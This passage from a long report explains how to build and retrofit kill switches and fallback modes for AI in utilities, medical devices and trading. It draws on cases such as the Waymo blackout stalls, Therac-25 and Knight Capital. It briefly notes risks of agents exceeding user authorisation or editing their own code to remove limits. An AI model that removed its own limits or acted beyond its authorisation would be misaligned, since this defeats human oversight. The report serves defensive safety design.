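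This worked for most of the afternoon. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that replies slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

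According to the filing, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually resumed driving itself. The total overstates how often the confirmation system blocked a road, because some stops were not at dark signals and some were caused by ordinary traffic.

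SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the city transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, and the authority may have counted stops as cars. The two sources agree better on retrievals. The authority reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, just under 4% of 1,593.

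Most cars moved again by themselves, but according to the authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The cars stopped and waited for a person because that was their fallback, not because anyone had pressed a kill switch. That is reasonable when one car gets stuck, but a blackout can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, which is a common-cause failure in the fallback. The autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks.

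Waymo handled the later shutdown of the service better. It had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. But at the hearing, the company declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

A utility could create the same kind of queue. Suppose a bad software update makes the AI fail at 200 pumping stations, and an operator must spend five minutes setting up each one by hand. Four operators would need more than four hours to reach them all, so each station's fallback has to run without human help for at least that long.

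### What the official guidance recommends

Governments have mostly responded with advice. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment when no human is involved. They judge that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. For any process that AI does help to run, they recommend:

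- a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control
- thresholds at which a non-AI system takes over
- contract terms that let the operator, and not only the supplier, disable AI features
- connections that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network
- safety and incident plans that cover how to bypass or replace the AI

This is close to the Simplex arrangement, but the agencies leave the engineering to the operator. Their section on failsafes sets no reliability target and does not require hardware, so a software setting that disables the AI might satisfy it. The guidance is also voluntary.

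Its emphasis on human involvement needs some care because, as the agencies themselves warn, problems can escalate before operators notice when AI directly influences control. They suggest using safety thresholds and alternative sensors to prompt operators to step in, which is better than asking someone to watch a screen. For fast hazards, though, crossing a threshold should trip the switch automatically, with the operator notified afterwards.

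Later guidance is more cautious about AI agents. Australia's cyber security centre issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) in May with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In its notice of the guidance, ASD's ACSC (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, which would rule out controlling a city's breakers. CISA's newest advice, from December 2026, concerns intruders who use AI, as Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

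Safety standards for AI are still being developed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report by the international standards bodies, covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. The certification company Nemko lists the report's main measures as non-AI backups, supervisory limits on the AI's output, and voting among several AI models. The first two fit the pumping station well. Voting is weaker protection if the models share training data or design flaws, for the same reason that a third identical relay adds little. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation, and ISO/IEC closed voting on a draft of its worked examples in April 2026.

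Operators may not be able to sustain manual control for as long as it takes to repair or replace a faulty AI, which could be weeks. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. A utility that installs an AI to run its pumps should therefore keep its old level controls connected and maintained, even if the AI runs the pumps more cheaply.

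## Building the switch into medical devices and hospitals

When a utility disconnects an AI, the old level controls can run the pumps. In a hospital, the fallback is often a nurse or doctor who is already looking after other patients. How quickly someone has to step in depends on what the AI does.

Some medical AI acts directly on the body, by running an insulin pump, adjusting a ventilator or an anaesthetic, or moving a surgical instrument. Stopping it without a replacement can injure the patient within hours, or within minutes if the patient cannot breathe unaided. Advisory software, such as a program that warns of a possible infection, is much easier to stop because clinicians still make the decisions. AI agents that order drugs, book appointments or write notes don't touch the patient, but staff and machines may keep acting on an agent's entries after it has been stopped.

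### Fallback modes in devices that act on the body

Many of these devices work as a closed loop, in which a sensor measures the patient, an algorithm chooses the treatment, and a pump or other mechanism delivers it. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin pumps, ventilators that adjust oxygen based on blood oxygen levels, and anaesthesia machines that adjust a drug based on brain activity. It refers manufacturers to an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, whose scope includes controllers that use neural networks (IEC, 2007).

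The standard defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. The FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device whose sensor becomes disconnected:

1. The device stops adjusting the dose and delivers the drug at a preset level.
2. It alerts the user, gives the reason and explains how to fix the problem.
3. It shows how much drug the patient has received and the recent vital signs, so that the user can decide what to do.
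4. Before automatic control resumes, it asks the user to enter any treatment given by hand, because the algorithm would otherwise work from the wrong total.

The guidance also recommends that a device in fallback mode not impede a user who wants to take over. Manufacturers should allow for the user's reaction time and test whether real users can do what the fallback requires of them.

This is a good basis for a kill switch, but it leaves two gaps. The fallback starts when the device detects a fault, and the device may not detect one when its algorithm produces a wrong assessment of a patient with high confidence, so a person also needs a way to trigger the fallback. The guidance also lets the manufacturer decide whether a separate circuit or the device's main software switches to the fallback, and only a separate circuit would be a hardware kill switch. The FDA's recommendations are not binding,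 and for machine learning the agency mostly asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training and to discuss their plans with it.

Returning to a preset level can itself be dangerous. The FDA warns that a closed-loop device can hide that a patient is getting worse by keeping a measurement steady. Suppose a ventilator starts a patient on 40% oxygen, and its AI gradually raises this to 80% as the lungs fail. The blood oxygen reading stays normal, so no alarm sounds. If a doctor then switches off the AI and the ventilator returns to 40%, the patient's oxygen supply suddenly halves. Holding the last setting would be safer here, but not if a faulty sensor had led the AI to turn the oxygen down. The best compromise is probably to hold the last setting within limits that the AI cannot change, and to show staff both the preset and last settings while someone examines the patient.

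An anaesthesia controller is easier to stop because an anaesthetist is normally in the room, so a fixed infusion rate only has to last until they take over, which is a short time. An autonomous surgical robot needs brakes that hold its instruments still, because an arm that went limp could tear tissue. The surgical team also needs a way to release and withdraw the instruments by hand.

### Cutting the AI out of an insulin pump

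An insulin pump has to work when no clinician is nearby. It delivers only rapid-acting insulin, so the body has no long-acting supply to draw on if delivery stops. Ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, start to develop within four to six hours of a pump failure, according to both *Effect of Insulin Pump Use on Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Type 1 Diabetes* and *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*. If a switch cut the pump's power at midnight, ketones could have been building up for one to three hours when the patient woke at seven.

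Clinicians leave a wide safety margin. *Diabetes and technology*, a review for general physicians, says a patient coming off a pump should get another form of insulin within an hour.

Insulin pump failures put some people in hospital. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis*, which covers ten years at a Norwegian university hospital, lists pump failure as the presumed cause of 24 of 306 ketoacidosis admissions. Pump users accounted for 83 of the 306, so the share among them was 29%. Three of the 24 cases involved automated insulin delivery. These figures don't show how often pumps fail, because they leave out everyone who noticed the problem and stayed out of hospital.

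The switch should therefore end the algorithm's control and leave the pump powered. A pump with a built-in hardware switch could work like this:

1. The patient holds down a button for a few seconds, and a circuit disconnects the algorithm's processor from the motor controls.
2. A small separate controller runs the motor at the patient's preset basal rate, which it reads from memory that the algorithm cannot change.
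3. An alarm sounds and vibrates until the patient responds.
4. The patient checks their blood glucose and sets meal doses by hand.
5. The algorithm stays disconnected until the patient or a clinician deliberately reconnects it and enters any insulin given in the meantime.

Doctors already use a software version of this cut. When someone with an automated pump is unwell and has ketones, *Diabetes and technology* advises switching to manual mode, which stops the glucose sensor communicating with the pump and leaves the pump working alone. The preset rate needs regular review, though, because a patient's needs can change over months while the algorithm makes the adjustments.

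If the algorithm has just given too much insulin, a basal rate adds more. The pump could offer a timed pause, but this would help only slightly, and the patient would still mainly need sugar. At a basal rate of one unit an hour, a one-hour pause after a four-unit overdose withholds only one unit.

Any pause in insulin must also end automatically, even though the algorithm should stay disconnected until someone resets it. In *A Case of Multifactorial Diabetic Ketoacidosis Acquired in the Intensive Care Unit*, staff stopped a patient's insulin infusion after a mildly low glucose reading of 69 mg/dL. About three hours later the reading was 182, and the unit's protocol called for restarting at half the previous rate. Nobody restarted the infusion, and it stayed off for 11 hours, by which time the reading had reached 471.

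The patient still needs a backup in case the pump itself breaks. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a set of British guidelines, advises all pump users to keep a supply of insulin pens.

### What happened with the Therac-25

The best-known case for hardware protection in medicine is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer relied on software for protection that hardware had previously provided. The Therac-25 was not an AI system, but designers of medical AI face the same choice.

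The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment, and a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the raw beam could hit the patient.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the machine's design back to the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both could work without their computers, which merely made them more convenient to use. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks, which block operation unless a condition is met. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced some of this hardware with software.

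A normal single dose is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The table gives later estimates of what the six patients received.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Scarring and minor disability |
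| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications, while terminally ill with cancer |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during most of that time. A different fault caused the second Yakima accident. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero.

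The Therac-20 contained the same fault that caused the Tyler accidents. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses and breakers on the university's machine tripped whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students were triggering the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. This is unusually direct evidence for hardware interlocks, because the same fault was fatal at Tyler.

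An emergency button could not have protected the first Tyler patient, who probably received the overdose in less than a second. The operator was in another room, with the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken. The machine displayed an underdose because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. AECL later added a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

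The Therac-25 also had a weak form of latching. After some faults it only paused, and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing one key. In the Hamilton accident, the display showed that no dose had been given after each pause, so the operator kept pressing the key. Operators had learned to ignore these messages, which at one clinic appeared about 40 times on some days. After the accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to require a full reset when the dose rate was wrong. AECL instead cut the permitted restarts from five to three, and required the full reset only after the later deaths.

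Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. AECL lacked a proper system for following up reports of injuries, and after Hamilton it claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer without being sure what had gone wrong. In a retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argued that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the software did what its designers specified but the specification was unsafe. An interlock can have the same problem, because one that checks a turntable's position cannot detect a wrong prescription that the machine delivers perfectly.

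The comparison with other devices is also limited because switching off a radiation beam is almost always safe. The patient can finish the treatment another day, while someone who depends on a ventilator or an insulin pump cannot wait that long.

### Turning off advisory software

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI turned off an advisory AI made by the medical-records company Epic. The software alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led to spurious alerts.

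Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared sepsis alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though patient numbers fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The study did not check how many alerts were correct, and some of the increase was expected because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses had reported too many alerts, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a busy ward.

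A soft pause was enough here because the model had no control over treatment and staff could still look for sepsis in the usual ways. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems using such tools have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. Each hospital should hold that control itself, because the same model can work well in one place and badly in another, and a single switch at the vendor would turn it off for everyone. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of American hospitals use Epic's tool and that its performance varies between them.

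Staff also need to know that the software is off. A nurse who is used to the alerts may take silence to mean that no patient has sepsis. A notice on every screen that normally shows the alerts would prevent this and cost far less than a relay.

### Stopping an agent that places orders

An agent that can order treatment needs a firmer stop. The switch should cut the agent off where its requests enter the hospital's record system, so that doctors can still read records and place their own orders. A signing device like the one described earlier for payments could also block the agent's new orders.

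Stopping the agent would not cancel the orders it has already placed. Suppose it has ordered an antibiotic every eight hours for seven days, or 21 doses, and someone stops it after the second dose. Nurses will still give the other 19. Cancelling all the agent's orders automatically would be just as risky, because most of them may be correct and some patients urgently need the drugs. The switch should instead produce a list of outstanding orders for a pharmacist or doctor to review, with the most dangerous drugs and the next doses due at the top. A hospital that cannot staff this review at night should not let the agent place orders then.

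Reviews of scheduling and note-writing agents can usually wait longer. But a cancelled scan or a wrong allergy in the notes can also cause harm, so someone still has to check the agents' recent changes.

### What a sudden outage does to hospitals

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world. The effect was much like that of a very broad latching kill switch, with the computers staying down until staff repaired each one by hand.

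*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 (34%) of 2,232 American hospitals that use Epic's records software. For about two weeks before and after the outage, the researchers repeatedly checked whether the hospitals' internet-connected systems responded.

The researchers then sorted 1,098 of the affected services by function. They classed 239, or 22%, as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. In one set of measurements, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

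The study used an internet scan, which would miss equipment with no outside connection, and it did not measure harm to patients. Some hospitals may have kept care going with internal workarounds. Evidence of harm from the earlier WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service is also limited. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that the attack made five hospitals divert emergency patients. It found no reported increase in deaths, but described deaths as a crude measure of harm.

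These events are a warning against putting all of a hospital's AI behind one switch, because restarting everything by hand would create the same kind of queue as at the pumping stations. A separate switch for each ward or device would limit how much has to be stopped and restarted at once.

Hospitals may have to rely on manual procedures for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto them by a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for these procedures, which earlier research has linked to more medical errors.

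### Where a hardware cut is safe

A hardware kill switch is suitable when the device can keep the patient safe until help arrives. If the device cannot, the hospital needs a trained person and a working alternative in place before anyone presses the switch.

| System | What the switch should cut | What must be ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation machine | The beam, automatically | Nothing urgent |
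| Insulin pump with a manual mode | The algorithm's control of the motor | A current basal rate and an alarm that wakes the patient |
| Insulin pump without a manual mode | The algorithm, once other insulin is available | Insulin pens and someone able to use them |
| Ventilator | The AI's control of the settings | Safe limits on the settings, and staff who can reach the bedside quickly |
| Anaesthesia controller | The AI's control of the drug | An anaesthetist in the room |
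| Surgical robot | The AI's control of movement, with brakes holding the instruments | A team able to withdraw the instruments and finish the operation |
| Advisory software | The alerts, through a soft pause | A clear notice and the usual clinical checks |
| Ordering agent | Its connection to the record system | Staff to review outstanding orders |
| Servers shared with patient records | Only the AI's own connections | Rehearsed paper procedures, in case the records fail too |

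## Building the switch into trading and payments

Financial regulators already require many trading firms to have ways of blocking or cancelling automated orders, whereas medical regulators mostly recommend fallback modes. The financial rules predate AI agents but cover orders from any kind of computer program, and neither the American nor the European version requires hardware.

### What the law already requires

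The main American rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange or a similar venue. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker needs controls designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
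- orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or the way they repeat

The broker must automate these checks if any electronic system helps carry out the trade. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer who connects an AI agent therefore cannot raise the agent's credit limit. The broker may use an exchange's tools, but it must understand them and set the limits itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that relied on vendors' tools without proper checks or let a trading venue set their limits.

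This separates the controls from the customer, which meets most of the requirements for an irrevocable override when the customer owns the agent. It helps much less when the broker runs the agent, because the agent and its limits are then inside the same firm. The rule also does not cover futures, and it describes blocking bad orders rather than a switch that stops everything.

The EU rule is closer to a kill switch. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they are connected to. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one agent's orders and leave the rest.

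Other articles of the regulation cover some of the six properties listed earlier. After a set number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, which is a form of latching. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Every year the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, which could reveal a stop that slows down under load. The regulation does not set a maximum time for the cancellation itself.

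These rules still apply to a system that requires human approval. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that an algorithm has still chosen the order's price, timing or size.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) lets firms combine "procedures and switches" rather than install a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all the orders. The control can be a web page. *Emergency Controls*, a help page from the trading software company CQG, describes one where the user selects orders by customer, trader or algorithm and then confirms the cancellation. Such a page is a soft pause, although it can work without the agent's cooperation.

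### Following an order from the agent to the exchange

Suppose an AI agent decides to buy 500 shares.

1. The agent sends the order to the broker, using a key for the customer's account. The customer can revoke the key.
2. The order reaches the broker's risk gateway, which checks it against the limits. The broker can block everything from that agent except cancellations.
3. The gateway passes the order to the exchange over a session, meaning a logged-in connection. Either side can end the session, and the broker can unplug the cable.
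4. The order waits at the exchange until it finds a seller. Until then, the exchange can cancel it.
5. The trade takes place. The only remedy now is to sell the shares.

As explained earlier, the main switch belongs at the gateway. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that many already run their checks on an internal server, so an order that breaks a limit cannot leave the firm.

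Some brokers run these checks on programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. Such a chip can check an order in about a millionth of a second and has no operating system to crash. But the limits it enforces usually come from an ordinary computer, and anyone who controls that computer can change them. The chip is a hardware kill switch only if the AI has no access to that computer. A designer could also wire a key switch directly to the chip, so that turning the key blocks the AI's new orders whatever limits the computer has set.

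Unplugging the cable is a hardware stop, but it also removes the broker's route for cancelling orders. Many exchanges solve this with cancel-on-disconnect. The broker's and exchange's computers send each other short "heartbeat" messages, and if these stop arriving, the exchange cancels the broker's waiting orders. A relay on the cable can trigger this dead-man's switch. However, the exchange may take some seconds to notice a lost connection, and the service often doesn't cancel orders that customers want to keep open for days. A broker should also give AI agents their own session, or disconnecting one agent could cancel everyone else's orders.

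*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires European exchanges to have their own kill function. They use it when a member asks for help because it cannot delete its own orders (for example, because its systems have frozen), when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after a suspension.

| Stopping point | Is it hardware? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer revokes the agent's key | No | Orders that the broker has already accepted |
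| Gateway check on a server | No | A fault in the server's software |
| Gateway check on a programmable chip | Yes, if the AI cannot change the limits | Catches only what simple rules can describe |
| Ending the session | No | Affects everyone who shares the session |
| Unplugging the cable | Yes | Leaves waiting orders in place without cancel-on-disconnect |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | No, but a physical cut can trigger it | May skip some orders |
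| Exchange's kill function | No | Trades that have already taken place |

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had controls at several earlier points in its systems but too few at the router, the last stop before the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the disaster to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when it had filled an order, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

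In July 2012 technicians installed new code that reused Power Peg's old "on" setting, but they missed one of eight servers. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the setting switched on, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept buying and selling long after it had filled the orders.

From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the shares were building up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router.

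Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Somebody needed the authority to disconnect the router before investigating.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

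The two sets of positions total $6.65 billion, or about $148 million for each of the 45 minutes. The $460 million loss averaged about $10 million a minute. In the table, both are assumed to have grown evenly.

| When the router stops | Positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds, at the $2 million limit | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
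| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

An early stop would probably have saved even more. Removing the new code partway through made the problem worse, and selling a very large position usually costs more per share because it pushes the price down.

A limit as low as $2 million might have caused false stops, since the account held positions from several sources. But at the same average rate, even a $50 million limit would have stopped the router in about 20 seconds. A person who took a minute to react would have let through nearly three times that amount. The SEC also notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would suit an AI agent well because it doesn't require knowing why the agent is trading.

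### What a stop leaves behind

Even a perfect stop after one minute would have left Knight with $148 million of unwanted positions. Smaller positions can also be dangerous if the stop separates a trade from its hedge. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell $10 million of index futures to offset losses from a general fall in the market. If the switch stops the agent between the two trades and the market then falls by 3%, the firm loses about $300,000.

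Cancelling all waiting orders can also remove protection, such as an order the agent left at the exchange to sell its shares if the price drops below a certain level. Article 12 lets a firm cancel "any or all" orders, so the firm can and should keep the ones that limit its losses.

The effects can spread if many firms stop trading at once. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which is the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many automated systems paused because prices were moving sharply. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but together they left so few buyers that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

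A law that made every firm's switch act at the same price drop could cause the same problem. Firms should set their own triggers, based on their own positions and errors, and leave it to the exchange to pause trading for everyone when the whole market is in trouble.

### Winding down the positions

The European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. They have to plan how they will manage the remaining orders and positions, and review and test their plans every year. A plan for a broker's own trading agent could work like this:

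1. A risk manager who does not report to the trading desk blocks the agent's new orders at the gateway.
2. Staff cancel its waiting orders, except those that limit losses.
3. They compare the broker's records with those of the exchange and the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, to find out what the agent really holds.
4. A human trader reduces the biggest risks first, for example by selling index futures against a large holding of shares.
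5. The trader sells the unwanted shares gradually.
6. The agent stays off until a designated person approves its return.

The fifth step can take days. Suppose the agent has bought 2 million shares in a company, and 5 million of the company's shares normally trade each day. If the trader keeps to 10% of that volume, selling the agent's shares takes four days. Selling them all in one morning would avoid four days of risk but could push the price down sharply. Step 4 reduces the main risks first, which gives the trader time to sell gradually.

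The trader also needs a way to sell that does not depend on whatever failed. At Knight, the faulty router was one of the main systems for sending orders to the market. A firm can open an account with a second broker in advance, or arrange to place orders by telephone. The market access rule still allows manual checks for orders handled entirely by hand.

If the firm cannot sell its positions itself, the clearing firm responsible for settling its trades may take them over and sell them, probably more quickly than the firm would have. When the agent belongs to a customer, the customer normally decides what to sell. A broker that stops thousands of customers' agents at once should expect many of those customers to be at work or asleep, and should immediately tell each one what the account holds and which orders it has cancelled.

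### Loans and payments

A faulty lending agent may do its damage over months. Suppose it approves 200 loans a day, and the first sign of trouble is a rise in missed payments after 90 days, when it has already approved 18,000 loans. A switch that acts in a second instead of an hour would prevent only about eight further loans. The lender would do better to have a person review a sample of decisions every day. If this revealed the fault within a week, the agent would have approved at most 1,400 loans.

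A soft pause is usually enough for lending, as long as staff can take over applications. It does not cancel loans that customers have already signed. Some applicants may be about to buy a house, so the pause should produce a list of urgent cases for staff.

Payments are the opposite, because instant payment systems typically move money within seconds and the sender's bank may be unable to get it back. As with an insulin overdose, the protection has to come first, so payments need a cap. The tamper-resistant signing device described earlier could enforce the cap by refusing to sign payments that total more than a set amount in any hour.

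Suppose a compromised agent sends a fraudster $2,000 every second. If staff need five minutes to stop it, it makes 300 payments, worth $600,000. With a cap of $50,000 an hour, the device stops signing after 25 payments, which holds the loss at $50,000 while staff investigate. A waiting period for new recipients would reduce the loss further. A-Team Insight also recommends a way to freeze an agent's task queue, which would stop scheduled payments.

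A low payment cap would block the monthly payroll, so someone needs a separate key to approve large payments. Stopping all payments for long is also risky. For example, a clearing house may declare a broker in default if the broker misses a payment, so staff need another way to make urgent payments.

### What supervisors said in 2025 and 2026

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA tells firms to use "hard blocks", meaning limits that traders cannot override. Firms should involve their risk and compliance departments when changing these limits. Doing the same for AI agents would help close the gap that the American rule leaves when a broker runs its own agent. ESMA also expects firms to be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and suggests they consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component.

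In a briefing it describes as non-binding, ESMA (2026) prefers firms to write hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible. This is poorly suited to AI, because an agent that can modify its own code might remove the limits. The most important limits should therefore also be at the gateway.

The EU's AI Act does not list trading algorithms as high-risk, although people sometimes claim it does. The high-risk uses are in Annex III, and the financial ones, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. ESMA confirms that the list currently leaves out AI-based trading, but the EU reviews it every year. The Act's human oversight requirement, Article 14, can therefore apply to an agent that scores applicants for personal loans but not to one that trades billions in shares.

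In Britain, the FCA found in August 2025 that all ten firms it reviewed had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for these checks, and some compliance staff did not understand them well, which would be a serious problem in an emergency.

FINRA made AI agents a new topic in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it lists include agents that act without human validation or go beyond what the user authorised, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A human trader might stop to ask why 212 orders had turned into millions, but an agent might not.

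The Bank of England has gone furthest in questioning the existing rules. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations of AI risks (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), one of the Bank's deputy governors, called for central banks to adapt quickly. Seers (2026) reports Breeden's view that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person check everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic.

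Part of Breeden's concern is that similar agents could react to the same event in the same way and amplify market swings (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised the same concern in November and added that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

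The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or halt trading across a market if faulty AI threatened it. Pausing everyone would avoid the flash-crash problem of a few firms trading in a nearly empty market. But it would also trap firms in positions they urgently needed to sell, so the pause would have to be short or allow some trades that reduce risk. Seers reports that the Bank is also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, effectively acting as its fallback controller.

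There may still be time to settle these questions for professional markets. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that human traders think fully agentic trading is still far off, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. But Robinhood's customers had already opened tens of thousands of agent accounts by July.

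## Retrofitting systems already in use

The trading agents that Robinhood's customers have connected are already running, and so is much of the AI in hospitals and utilities. Adding a kill switch to a system in service is called a retrofit. It is harder than building the switch in from the start, because people still depend on the system while engineers work on it. The job has seven steps:

1. Find every place where an AI holds control, including AI inside software bought for another purpose.
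2. Map every path from the AI to equipment, money or patients.
3. Choose a way to block each path.
4. Define the fallback, and run the process on it before relying on it.
5. Install the switch during planned downtime, at one site first.
6. Get any new approval the change requires before giving control back to the AI.
7. Retrain the staff who will press the switch and run the fallback.

### Finding the AI and tracing its connections

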